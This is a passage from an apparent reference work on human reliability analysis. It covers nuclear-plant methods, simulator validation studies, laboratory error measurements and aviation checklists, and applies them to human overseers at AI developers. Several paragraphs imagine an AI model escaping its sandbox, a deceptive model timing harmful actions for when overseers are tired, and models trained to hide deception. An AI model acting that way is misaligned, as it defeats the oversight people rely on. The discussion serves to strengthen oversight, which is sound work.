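The methods suit routine tasks because analysts apply them to accidents for which somebody has already decided what a correct response would be, even if the accident has never happened at the plant. According to the NRC's guidance, analysts choose which responses to study by starting with the plant's emergency procedures, instructions for responding to alarms, training material and record of past disruptions. From these they work out what the crew is supposed to do, which signals should prompt the action, and how much time is available.

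Crews also practise for emergencies. Under the NRC's training rules, operators must handle a loss of coolant, a loss of electrical power and a loss of feedwater every year, and a reactor trip and a break in a main steam line every two years. They can do this on a simulator. The NRC may approve a different training programme if the plant has designed it systematically. Operators must also pass an annual operating test and regularly review the emergency procedures. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts (or five twelve-hour shifts) in a quarter loses active status and needs at least 40 hours under supervision to regain it.

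A drill is informative only if the simulated plant behaves like the real one. Federal regulations in the eCFR require a simulator used for operating tests to respond as expected to an operator's actions in normal, transient and accident conditions.

These drills provide the count that real accidents are too rare to provide. *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* describes a system that the NRC developed because analysts had too little suitable data for estimating error probabilities. An agreement with the operator of the South Texas nuclear plant was meant to make the system usable in ordinary operator training. In a later release of the data, the NRC lists the number of trials for each combination of conditions and the number in which the crew's performance was unsatisfactory, which are the two numbers in the definition of a human error probability.

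The NRC says analysts should not normally give credit for actions that nobody has written down or rehearsed, meaning they should not count on those actions to make the plant safer. The same applies to "heroic" actions, such as entering an area of extreme radiation. An analyst may make an exception for something simple that any skilled operator could do without instructions, but has to justify it.

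The guidance makes a related distinction between recovery and repair. If a pump fails, operators may be able to recover by switching to a different water supply. An analyst can estimate the chance that they do so correctly, because the steps are the same whatever was wrong with the pump. But the right way to repair the pump depends on why it failed, which nobody knows in advance, so the NRC says that HRA techniques cannot be used for repairs.

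The same rule would be uncomfortable for some AI developers. Suppose a company's safety plan relied on staff to cut off a model that had escaped from its sandbox, but nobody had written down how to do it or tried it. A nuclear analyst would normally leave the action out and calculate the risk as though the model stayed connected, rather than look for a base rate.

A rare response remains less reliable than a routine one, even when it has been rehearsed. The NRC recommends that initial estimates of error probability, which analysts deliberately set high, be at least 0.01 for errors before an accident and generally at least 0.1 for errors during one. The final estimate might be 0.001 or lower for a clear, simple action with good training and plenty of time. If the situation is confusing, the crew seldom practises the action and only a fast crew would finish in time, 0.5 or even 1 can be reasonable.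 The NRC also suggests that the combined probability of the errors in one accident should not go below about 0.00001, however many would have to coincide, because something outside the analysis, such as a heart attack, could always intervene.

A crew cannot rehearse everything, as the operators at Three Mile Island found. A relief valve stayed open for a long time despite new signs of trouble and the arrival of new people, and the NRC uses this example to warn that a crew may cling to its first interpretation. NRC analysts are supposed to look for conditions in which the procedures fit badly, but according to the agency's guidance, analyses had not generally covered harmful actions outside the expected response. ATHEANA analysts do search for these situations, but the NRC says they rely on panels of experts for the probabilities. The NRC designed the version of IDHEAS for reactors running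 at power to handle a more tractable problem, the errors that trained crews make in required responses to disturbances.

The methods work best where an organisation can specify a task and practise it. Doing the task every day provides this practice, and for many jobs is the cheapest way to get it, but simulated accidents can also provide it if they are realistic enough.

Doing a task often isn't enough to measure its error rate either. A reviewer at an AI developer might read 200 flagged conversations a week, deciding whether each shows an attempt at deception. If nobody can tell which decisions were right, 10,000 of them a year will show how often reviewers disagree but very little about how often they are wrong. Mixing in test cases with known answers would help, so long as they resemble the real ones.

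### The debate about AI developers

Most of the debate about AI developers has concerned high-reliability organisations or engineering practice in general, and hardly any of it has concerned HRA. The same issues apply to HRA, though, because both sides are asking whether methods from well-understood industries would still work in research.

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that organisations using AI should work as high-reliability organisations, because every AI system has a human organisation around it and powerful technology magnifies that organisation's mistakes. High-reliability organisations, he writes, assume that there are failures they have not yet seen, and they treat a long quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They keep a small group closely aware of what the system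 is doing, let anyone halt operations, and practise combining familiar actions in new ways.

Dietterich's account suggests that these organisations are good at more than routine, because their teams practise responding to surprises as well as following procedures. An HRA analyst could use such an exercise to measure, for example, how often a team raised the alarm in time, but would struggle to score the improvised part, where several different responses might have been reasonable. Research on organisations is more useful for that part than error probabilities.

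Dietterich's most concrete example is face recognition. In 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought the force could still use the system reliably if people checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the mistakes. He could not imagine an arrangement that would let a lone officer do the same with a body camera while confronting someone believed to be armed. Even if the software were identical, the force can define, staff and measure the task of checking alarms at an event but not during such a confrontation. Dietterich advised against using AI in settings where the surrounding organisation cannot be reliable.

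His paper is a short note, and he did not test the proposal. He mentions that the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner, but he gives no figures for what changed.

Raymond Arnold was more doubtful in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), a post of rough notes on the forum LessWrong, based on about ten hours' reading. He pointed out that power plants, aircraft carriers and hospitals do roughly the same thing over and over, and that when they get it wrong, an accident tends to follow soon. AI research gives slower and less definite feedback. Arnold suspected that designing new aircraft or doing dangerous biology research might be a better comparison, though he had not yet found good material on either.

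He expected AI companies to benefit from the literature's advice to track failures, audit their own practices, communicate quickly and resist simple explanations. He was less sure about leaving decisions to whoever has the most expertise, because the best designer of AI systems may not think carefully about safety. He thought the advice to concentrate on operations over strategy suited people who have to react in the moment, which he didn't think research companies usually have to do.

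Arnold also looked at hospitals, where managers had tried to copy high-reliability organisations. One report claimed that serious safety events had fallen to zero over nine years. He found this hard to believe, and noted that the definition of such an event depended on a vague "standard of care." His doubt is reasonable, because a hospital that relies on staff to report unusual events can get to zero through better care or worse reporting, and nobody can tell which from the count alone.

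Arnold is right about feedback in research, but feedback also depends on what an organisation chooses to measure. Accidents are too rare to give nuclear operators much feedback on their responses, so operators get it from simulators they are required to use. An AI developer can't build a simulator for research hunches, but it could build one for the steps staff take to contain a misbehaving model, which are closer to operations than to research.

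A commenter under Arnold's post was harsher, arguing that checklists work in aviation and medicine because people understand those domains well enough to know what to list, and that AI research is mostly not like that. The commenter predicted that companies will end up with symbolic gestures and the "normalization of deviance" if they import expensive practices that don't fit or that they cannot test by simulating failures. Simon Willison explains that phrase, which is Diane Vaughan's, as what happens when an organisation ignores its safety rules, gets away with it, and builds the habit into its culture. The usual example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

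The commenter offered no data, but the mechanism is plausible. If engineers have to tick 40 boxes before each experiment and 35 are plainly irrelevant, they will learn to tick all of them without looking, including the five that matter. HRA has a partial defence against this, because the NRC lets analysts give credit for an independent check if staff use a written checklist and if walk-throughs and plant experience confirm that they do the check. Analysts who follow that guidance should discover that staff are ticking the boxes without checking. The defence depends on someone being willing to refuse the credit, and it would be weaker at a company that assessed its own work.

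The commenter did expect a few things to transfer, including a culture in which people can report errors without unfair punishment. Aviation offered two more specific lessons. Airliners carry more crew than a quiet flight needs, so that someone is free when the workload jumps, and accidents happen when junior crew members are too timid to tell the captain about a mistake. An AI developer could apply these lessons to tasks that are not well understood, and without calculating anything, by giving its overseers spare time and protecting people who challenge a senior researcher.

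Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at a company where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package that had to survive in the Sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), he replies to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the "dumbest mistakes" that smart people had made. Achiam wanted developers to write hundreds of pages describing how AI systems should behave in each application and how much error would be acceptable.

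Byrnes replies that engineers start out knowing exactly what a device should do in every situation they care about. For example, a sensor must report a quantity at a set interval, with noise below a set limit. Nobody could write an equivalent specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI able to found and run an innovative company on its own. Jeff Bezos had no instructions in 1994 for building a cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. An AI system that could do the same would be valuable because it wouldn't need instructions.

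Byrnes still sees value in engineering practice. The sensor package had to work on its first visit to the Sun, and he thinks that powerful AI systems will also reach a point where there is no second attempt. He calls deep understanding, tests that could expose gaps in it, and scrupulous attention to detail "the bare minimum" for getting something right the first time. He says he doesn't know how to apply these practices to AGI, but he suspects that the specification would have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions.

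Some readers thought Byrnes was aiming too high. One suggested making narrow pieces of AI behaviour very reliable, such as getting a model to respond correctly to certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless at speed in cold rain. Another reader recommended the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which starts from outcomes to prevent. For example, engineers can protect a device from lightning by making sure it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm, without describing everything it does. Byrnes had already addressed a version of this idea in his original post, where he argued that a clever AI system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions.

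Most of this dispute is about specifying what an AI system should do. HRA only requires specifying what staff should do, which is much easier. Nobody can say in advance which business an AI chief executive ought to start, but a company can say that two people must approve any request by a model for access to a new system, and that they must refuse if the request doesn't state a purpose. It can then observe how often they follow the rule. A company can write a few pages of such rules for the overseers of AGI even if Achiam's hundreds of pages can't be written for AGI itself.

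Byrnes's argument still matters indirectly for staff. He expects advanced systems to make so many decisions, so quickly, that people could not realistically keep track of whether they were good. An overseer cannot be reliable at an impossible task, and adjusting the estimate with performance shaping factors will not change that. His point about the car also applies to people, because an error rate from drills with today's models may be a poor guide to how well the same staff would supervise a much more capable one.

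A deceptive model would cause a further problem. Swain and Guttmann's 1980 draft for the NRC excluded malevolent behaviour, and the methods assume that faults arise regardless of who is on duty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an overseer misses 1% of harmful actions on average, but that all the misses occur in the last hours of night shifts. If those hours make up 5% of the total, the overseer misses 20% of harmful actions during them. The 1% figure is right if harmful actions happen at random times, but if a model has learned when its overseers are tired and waits for those hours, the right figure is 20%. The average error rate is then close to useless, although an analysis that had identified the weak hours would be more valuable than it would be if the timing were random.

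Specifications can also be wrong. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute no accident of a modern aircraft to a failure in verification, the step that confirms that a system meets its safety requirements. The failures came earlier, when people should have checked that the requirements covered every hazard. In the crashes caused by the Boeing 737's MCAS software, nobody had dealt properly with the possibility of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, an overseer could follow a containment procedure perfectly and still let a model escape by a route the procedure omitted, and an analyst who measures errors against the procedure would record a success.

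Bloomfield and Rushby think the traditional steps are hard to apply to foundation models (general-purpose models that other companies build into their own products) because the developer doesn't know where a model will be used. They add that guidance on human factors usually assumes a trained operator, while anyone may use an AI system. This is a good reason to start with a developer's own staff, because the company chooses them, can train them, and knows which tools they use.

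The former ExxonMobil engineer whose essay MIRI published is pessimistic about risk assessment for AI in general, and thinks traditional methods mostly fail for the long-term effects of AI systems smarter than people. But the engineer recommends some concepts from the field, and the most useful here is the difference between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not notice a flat spare until they need it. Refinery valves that staff use only in emergencies are dangerous for the same reason. The engineer worries that developers could create hidden failures in AI systems by training them to pass tests for deception, which may teach the systems to conceal deception.

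Errors in much of overseers' work can go unnoticed, like a flat spare tyre. When a reviewer approves a harmful action and nothing visible follows, nobody learns of the error, and the reviewer may become more confident. Refineries test valves before anyone needs them, and planted faults or drills would test people in the same way. The shortage of historical records is also less of a problem for staff than for models. A company could collect several thousand observations of its reviewers within a year, while nobody has decades of records on a three-month-old model.

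The essay usefully warns against expecting too much from such numbers. It cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who would have left the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above 3 in 1,000,000. The NRC's suggested floor for a combination of human errors is 0.00001, or 10 in 1,000,000. That floor applies once an accident has begun, so the overall risk can be lower if accidents are rare. But if a dangerous situation arose every week, a developer could not meet Compton's standard by adding more human checks.

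### When HRA would be relevant to AI staff

HRA is most likely to be worth the effort for a task at an AI developer when all six of the following conditions hold. The set is this reference's own synthesis of the arguments above and does not appear in any source.

1. **The task recurs, or staff can rehearse it.** A daily check qualifies, and so does an emergency shutdown if the company can stage a realistic drill. If neither is possible, an analyst has to rely on expert judgement and should expect wide disagreement.
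2. **Someone can state the correct action beforehand.** It needn't be a single action. "Refuse, or ask a second person" is enough if everyone can agree afterwards whether the overseer did one of them. Where experts would disagree about the answer, a second opinion or more time to think may help more than an error rate.
3. **An error could lead to serious harm.** A task can be perfectly suited to HRA and not worth analysing. The answer may change when the company adds or removes a safeguard.
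4. **Errors come to light.** Some announce themselves. For the rest, the company needs planted faults, independent repeats of a sample of the work, or records good enough for someone to reconstruct what happened.
5. **The task stays much the same for long enough to learn from.** If a new model or a new tool changes the task every month, last quarter's error rate describes work that no longer exists. A company may be able to keep the human part stable, for instance with a standard approval screen, while the systems behind it change.
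6. **A person still has to do it.** When software takes over a check, the human task doesn't always vanish. Somebody configures the software, maintains it and answers its alarms, and an analyst should study those tasks instead. If the system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, there may be no human task left to improve.

Which tasks at AI developers meet these conditions today has to be established empirically, and may differ from one team to the next. An analyst needs nearly all of the conditions to put a defensible number on an error, which is Kirwan's second aim. Without that number, an analyst can still pursue the first and third aims, listing the ways a task could go wrong and redesigning the worst step. For those, it may be enough that someone can describe the task and that the harm would be serious.

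An imaginary drill shows how this might work for a rare event. A company writes a procedure for when a model has left its sandbox: revoke the model's credentials, block outgoing traffic, save the logs, and telephone any organisation the model has reached. Ten members of staff each practise it four times a year, without warning, in a copy of the real system, and an observer records every step they omit or get wrong. If all 40 attempts went well, the probability of error could still plausibly be as high as 7%, or somewhat higher because the same ten people made all the attempts. If the company rebuilt its systems every quarter, only the latest ten attempts would apply to the current procedure, and the figure would rise to 26%.

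Those percentages are too crude to support any claim of safety, though they are better than having no idea. The drills might be worth running simply because they can expose problems the company can fix. For example, if three people get stuck because the instructions for blocking traffic are on an internal page they lost access to when they revoked the credentials, the company can print the page.

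## Tests of the methods in simulators and laboratories

An HRA estimate is a prediction, so researchers can test it by having people do the task and counting their errors. But analysts mostly care about rare errors, which seldom show up in a small number of attempts. Researchers have addressed this problem by choosing tasks with previously measured error rates, or tasks so hard that many people would fail them.

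### Kirwan's validation of THERP, HEART and JHEDI

In a validation exercise published in 1996 and 1997, Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 analysts to estimate the error rates for 30 tasks from written descriptions. The researchers knew the true rates but withheld them from the analysts. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method that Kirwan had developed for a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. About 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value, and about 38% within a factor of three. No method was clearly the best. For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates had a statistically significant correlation with the true rates.

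That is a respectable result, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. If the true probability is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 counts as accurate. If the earlier estimate for the sandbox check, 0.009, were accurate to within a factor of ten, the checker might miss 45 of 500 sandboxes that were connected to the internet, or none. An analyst could still use such an estimate to decide that the check needs attention before another task with an estimate of 0.00001, but it would be a poor basis for telling a regulator how safe the check is.

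### The Halden study

Most earlier benchmarks had compared methods with one another instead of with people's performance, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*. In the study it discusses, 14 crews of licensed operators performed hard tasks while responding to accidents in a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden in Norway, as the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) explains. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how the crews would do, and one team used two methods, which made 14 analyses. The methods included HEART, SPAR-H, ATHEANA, MERMOS and several relatives of THERP.

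The researchers didn't tell the crews which accidents to expect, didn't show the predictions to the staff who scored the crews, and didn't give the scores to the experts reviewing the predictions until the experts had finished.

The tests used two kinds of accident. In one, a tube burst inside a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to make steam. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply. Each accident had a basic version and a harder one, in which some instrument readings were missing or wrong. The table shows eight of the twelve actions the researchers could score.

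| What the crew had to do | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Notice within five minutes that a relief valve was leaking | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry, with two of three level gauges wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Identify and isolate the burst steam generator, with no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly, with a pump fault | 2 of 14 |
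| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly, without the pump fault | 1 of 14 |
| Identify and isolate the burst steam generator, with normal readings | 1 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry, with working gauges | 0 of 10 |
| Isolate a relief valve that would not close, within five minutes | 0 of 7 |

Crews often failed by acting too late. All 14 eventually found and isolated the burst steam generator in both versions of the accident, but half took too long when the radiation readings were missing.

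As a group, the analysts predicted fairly well which actions would be hard, but they were much worse at predicting how hard. For each action in the burst-tube accidents, the researchers set aside the highest and lowest estimates, and the rest still differed by as much as a factor of 100. In the accidents with no water supply, the spread was about tenfold. Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest actions. A team using ASEP, Swain's shortened version of THERP, put the probability of error on the leaking valve at 0.025, but all seven crews missed it.

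No method in the study was consistently cautious or consistently optimistic, including ASEP, which is supposed to be cautious. The same ASEP team predicted an error probability of 0.312 for an action that none of seven crews got wrong. Regulators often use a quick method to screen out minor risks, assuming that if its estimates are wrong, they are too high. The NRC warns that the Halden results don't support that assumption.

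Much of the optimism came from treating a crew's thinking as finished once the crew had opened the right procedure. The faulty gauges show why this is a mistake. The procedure told crews to start emergency cooling when the water level in two steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the three gauges were stuck above that level, so the readings could never meet this condition. To notice the problem, someone had to watch the levels over time and ask why two of the readings had stopped falling. Meanwhile, the crew was busy with the same procedure's instructions to restore the water supply by a route that the researchers had made impossible.

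Only one crew diagnosed the fault. Its reactor operator realised that the true levels must be below 12% and persuaded the supervisor to start the cooling, with the level at 3%. Two other crews succeeded by accident because they let the reactor's pressure rise until it triggered a different instruction to start the same cooling. A simple count gives three successes in ten, although two of those crews had not diagnosed the fault and had made the situation worse.

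Analysts using ATHEANA and MERMOS look for circumstances that could mislead a competent crew. They tended to describe such difficulties more fully, and their accounts often resembled what the crews later did. Their probabilities were not reliably better, because they had no dependable way to derive a probability from a good description. Analysts using simpler methods sometimes reached a reasonable probability even when their descriptions missed most of what happened.

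The study also provided a rare test of dependence. The seven crews that failed to start the cooling in time had a second chance before the reactor's core would be damaged. Most of the analysis teams used dependence rules based on THERP, which can raise the probability of a second error after a first but never lower it, so they predicted considerable difficulty. All seven crews succeeded. By then they had 25 more minutes, the distracting work on the water supply was over, and the levels on the trend display had become flat lines that made the broken gauges easier to spot. Seven crews and one pair of actions are too little evidence to overturn the dependence formulas, but the result suggests that analysts should consider what a crew will learn after a first error before assuming that it makes a second more likely.

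Two teams used SPAR-H, one made up mostly of NRC staff and one from Idaho National Laboratory. Only the NRC team was too optimistic about the hardest actions. It treated most of the tasks as actions without diagnosis because the crews were following procedures, and it could cite SPAR-H's guidance in support. SPAR-H's base error rate for actions is a tenth of its rate for diagnosis. The two teams also counted the misleading instruments under different performance shaping factors, which have different multipliers.

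The small number of crews limits what anyone can conclude about the easier actions. If none of 14 crews fails, the researchers' calculation gives a 90% range for the error probability of about 0.0001 to 0.13, so two predictions that differ by a factor of 1,000 could both fall within it. The researchers therefore ranked the actions by difficulty, using near misses and recordings of the crews as well as failures. They gave more weight to this ranking and to the causes of trouble than to how closely the predicted and observed probabilities matched.

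The conditions were also somewhat artificial. Each crew was one operator short and worked from computer screens instead of the conventional panels used at its own plant. The screens caused little trouble in the gauge problem, but the missing operator left the others with less time to watch the water levels. Some of the failures may therefore be more typical of a short-handed crew than of a normal one.

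### The US study

The Halden researchers could not separate the effect of a method from the effect of the people applying it, because only one pair of teams used the same method. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) was a follow-up designed to separate the two. Nine teams took part, with at least two using each of four methods. The methods were ASEP, SPAR-H, ATHEANA, and a combination of decision trees and time curves from the American electricity industry. Unlike the Halden teams, the analysts could also visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the instructors, as analysts normally do.

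Only four crews took part, and a simulator fault prevented one of them from finishing an accident. The researchers obtained results for four actions:

| What the crew had to do | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Stop the reactor's coolant pumps and start a backup pump before the seals overheated | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a burst steam generator after a loss of water supply had masked the burst | 3 of 4 |
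| Start emergency cooling after a loss of water supply | 0 of 4 |
| Isolate a burst steam generator in a standard accident | 0 of 3 |

The predictions were closer together than at Halden. For most actions the highest estimate was 10 to 30 times the lowest, and the estimates generally fell as the actions became easier. Every team correctly picked the standard accident as the easiest, but the teams disagreed most about that action, by a factor of about 1,000. The crews succeeded at it three times out of three, which is consistent with an error probability anywhere from 0.0006 to 0.44, too wide a range to tell which team was closest. Every crew failed the hardest action, and the analysts seem to have been too optimistic about it, except those using ASEP.

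Teams that used the same method usually produced estimates within a factor of ten of each other. However, Forester and colleagues found that teams with similar estimates often had different reasons for them, and called the agreement "somewhat serendipitous". For the standard accident, one team counted 14 separate steps that a crew could get wrong when isolating the steam generator, while another team using the same tables of error rates counted two. Two ASEP teams interviewed instructors about the hardest action, and one thought that the crews' experience would help them while the other thought their training was inadequate.

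Small differences in judgement could greatly change the estimated probability of error. In the hardest action, the seals overheated after roughly eight minutes. One team thought a crew would need six minutes to respond, and another thought it would need eight and a half. On the time curve they used, increasing the estimated response time from seven minutes to nine would raise the error probability from 0.01 to 1. SPAR-H analysts also disagreed about how to classify a misleading reading of water flow. One team classified it as complexity, for which the largest multiplier is 5, and the other as a display fault, for which the largest multiplier is 50.

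Disagreements like these matter even when the totals match, because people use HRA to decide what to fix. Plant managers might change the training if they expect crews to struggle to interpret a situation, but change the labels if they expect crews to press the wrong button. An AI developer that hired two analysts to study its containment procedure could get the same error probability from both but incompatible lists of repairs.

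The research suggested two ways to get better results from existing methods. Among the three teams using the electricity industry's methods, those that interviewed instructors at greater length generally made more accurate predictions. Several teams could also have caught their own mistakes by comparing their final numbers and checking that the hardest task had the highest. Some of the improvement since Halden may have come from practice, because several of the analysts had taken part in both studies and most of the rest knew the Halden results.

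The crews in both studies knew they were in a simulator, so they could expect something to go wrong soon and knew nobody would get hurt. A real accident may happen after ten uneventful years, to people who doubt their instruments and fear for their lives. The studies can't show how much difference this makes. The researchers also didn't ask the analysts to predict decisions made outside the control room, such as whether managers would postpone maintenance or cut the size of a crew. Researchers would struggle to score judgements with no agreed right answer, such as an AI developer's decision to release a model.

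### Biology's borrowed error rates

Biologists came to HRA much later than nuclear engineers. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, and Gryphon delivered its report in 2016. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, describe their team's attempt to estimate how often laboratory staff make mistakes.

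Gryphon concluded that human error dominated the risk of a laboratory accident. Most of the plausible routes to an infection or a release begin with a person's mistake, such as a spill or a needlestick. People also fail more often than equipment does. In one of Gryphon's scenarios, the chance that someone would respond wrongly to the alarm for a failed exhaust fan was about 30 times the chance that the fan would fail. People can also make an accident far worse after it has begun, for example by failing to report an exposure and then infecting others. Ritterson and Casagrande thought this might be the most important way that human error contributes to the risk.

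But Gryphon had hardly any data on how often these errors occur. Earlier assessments of laboratories had measured equipment failures in detail but had either left out human error or used one rate for every kind of mistake. Gryphon found only one source of error measurements from biological work, for which Ritterson and Casagrande cite a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. For everything else, Gryphon used rates for similar errors in other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. Partly because of such gaps, it could say which experiments were riskier than others but not how risky any of them was.

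The finding that human error dominates therefore rests partly on borrowed numbers. If the real rate of wrong responses to the airflow alarm were 30 times lower than Gryphon assumed, the person and the fan would be equally reliable. The conclusion is still probably right, because the other arguments for it don't depend on the exact rates and accident records also support it. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites 309 incidents from 2000 to 2021, and staff's procedural errors were associated with 69.3% of them. But a laboratory manager couldn't have used Gryphon's figures to decide whether a second pair of gloves was worthwhile.

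### Biology's measured error rates

Casagrande (2019), in *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research Is Critically Needed*, proposed a fairly simple remedy. Researchers could watch people handle small volumes of liquid in real and mock laboratories and count the spills and splashes. Casagrande wanted the government to spend $10 million a year on such work. A private funder, Open Philanthropy, acted first. Its *Gryphon Scientific — Empirical Biosafety Research* records a recommended grant of $2 million over three years, from May 2020. *Rate of Splashes When Opening Microfuge Tubes with Various Methods* (Wyneken, Cerles and colleagues, 2023) reported how often people splash the contents of small snap-cap tubes when they open them.

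Kim, Wyneken and colleagues (2024) describe their study, *Rate of Errors During Routine Biological Manipulations*, as the first large-scale investigation of human reliability in life sciences laboratories. They ran two sets of experiments, both using GloGerm, a harmless substance that glows under ultraviolet light and so reveals spilled liquid.

The first set took place in working clinical laboratories in Brazil, Jordan and Tunisia. The researchers added dummy samples containing GloGerm to the normal workflow, and staff processed them like patient samples. The researchers examined the surfaces for contamination at the end of the shift. For the second set, volunteers in training laboratories at two American universities repeatedly used a pipette to transfer GloGerm solution into plates with 96 small wells. The researchers inspected the work area after each plate.

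The typical volunteer with significant laboratory experience made about 4 errors per 1,000 manipulations, and the typical volunteer with little experience made about 8. If filling each well counts as one manipulation and errors are independent, an experienced volunteer would make at least one error on about 32% of plates, and an inexperienced one on about 54%.

An estimate taken from HEART could have been far from these measured rates. An analyst might reasonably have called pipetting "routine, highly practised and rapid", with a base rate of 0.02, or "completely familiar" and done many times an hour, with a base rate of 0.0004. The measured rate for experienced volunteers, 0.004, is a fifth of the first and ten times the second. Both estimates would have passed Kirwan's test of accuracy, but the first would have led a laboratory to expect 20 spills in every 1,000 transfers, and the second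 fewer than one.

Kim and colleagues also asked the volunteers to say when they thought they had made an error. The volunteers noticed at most 52% of their mistakes. A laboratory that relied on its staff to report spills would miss about half of them even if everyone were honest. This may be the study's most useful figure for other fields, because it distinguishes unnoticed errors from concealed ones.

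The clinical staff thought the dummy samples were patients' blood, while the volunteers knew that theirs were harmless. The two sets of experiments still gave comparable error rates, although the staff might have been expected to be more careful. The researchers concluded that volunteers working with harmless material can stand in for real laboratory staff, which makes further measurements much cheaper.

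The method detects only mistakes that leave liquid in the wrong place, so it misses errors such as mislabelling a tube. The figure of 4 in 1,000 is also not the chance of an infection, which depends on the microbe, the amount spilled and the worker's protective equipment as well. And because the published rates are for the median volunteer, they might not reflect a few people who make far more mistakes than everyone else. Casagrande suspected in 2019 that about 20% of laboratory workers might cause 80% of the harm from accidents, though he had no data to prove it. If he is right, using the median to estimate the total number of spills gives too low a number.

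The hardest part of Gryphon's problem also remains unsolved, because a pipetting experiment can't show how often someone who has just been exposed to a dangerous virus will panic, or go home without telling anyone. Researchers could stage drills, but the volunteers would know that they weren't infected, and that might change how they react to an exposure much more than it changes how well they pipette.

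Even so, within eight years researchers in biology went from borrowing an error rate to measuring their own for at least some of their most common tasks. An AI developer could copy both designs by planting faults in the normal queue of sandbox checks, in place of the dummy samples, and by having volunteers configure practice sandboxes repeatedly and record every error they believed they had made. Comparing the two sets of results would show whether people check more carefully when they know someone is testing them.

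The main obstacle would be the number of attempts needed. At 4 errors per 1,000 attempts, researchers need about 2,500 attempts to see ten errors. A volunteer with a pipette makes that many attempts in 26 plates. If checking a sandbox takes ten minutes, the same number of checks would take more than 400 hours, so a developer would do better to start with the steps that staff can repeat quickly or get wrong most often.

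## Records from airlines, nuclear plants and biology laboratories

Most of what hazardous industries do to prevent errors involves no calculation. Pilots read checklists aloud, nuclear technicians repeat instructions back to whoever gave them, and laboratory staff report spills. Researchers have rarely tested these practices as carefully as the Halden team tested HRA methods, so the evidence comes mainly from accident records, incident reports and observations of people at work.

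### Checklists and crew training

Checklists became standard in aviation after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in 1935. Its experienced crew had forgotten to release a lock on the tail controls, and army pilots responded by writing short lists of checks for each stage of a flight. Airline crews today usually set up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads out each checklist item while the other looks at the control and states its position, which gives them a second chance to catch a lapse.

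A checklist may not catch a missed step if the crew reply to it automatically. Before Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed on take-off at Dallas in 1988, the cockpit recorder captured the correct reply to the checklist item about the wing flaps, but investigators concluded that the crew had never extended them. A warning horn also failed to sound, and 14 of the 108 people on board died.

No airline would test checklists by flying some of its passengers without them, so the most informative studies come from surgery. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, though the study had no control group. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario before and after they adopted surgical checklists. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough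 to be due to chance, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations. Staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, which the reported figures wouldn't show, or the earlier study may have credited the checklist with improvements that had other causes.

Crew resource management trains crews to question and correct one another. In 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear fault, until the aircraft ran out of fuel. The other crew members knew that fuel was low but never said so forcefully enough to change the captain's plan, and ten people died. United began this training in 1981, and other airlines followed. It teaches captains to ask for objections, and junior crew to state the problem, propose an action and speak up again if the captain ignores them.

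Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of this training in 2001. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and worked together better afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish whether it prevented accidents. Crashes are too rare for an airline to compare the crash rates of trained and untrained crews. Airlines also installed terrain alarms, better simulators and more reliable engines during the same decades, and any of these could explain part of the fall in accidents.

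### Observers and near-miss reports

Some airlines put trained observers in the spare cockpit seat on ordinary flights. The observers record each error and how the crew dealt with it, but not the pilots' names, and the airline agrees not to punish anyone for what the observers see. In audits that Robert Helmreich described in 2000, more than half of the errors were deliberate departures from procedure. Only about 2% of these departures had any consequences, which may be why crews kept making them. Errors caused by a lack of skill were much rarer, but most had consequences.

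Observers also record the flights on which nothing goes wrong, so an airline can calculate errors per flight. But pilots are probably more careful when they are being observed, so the true rates are likely to be higher.

Confidential reporting of near misses grew out of a crash in 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

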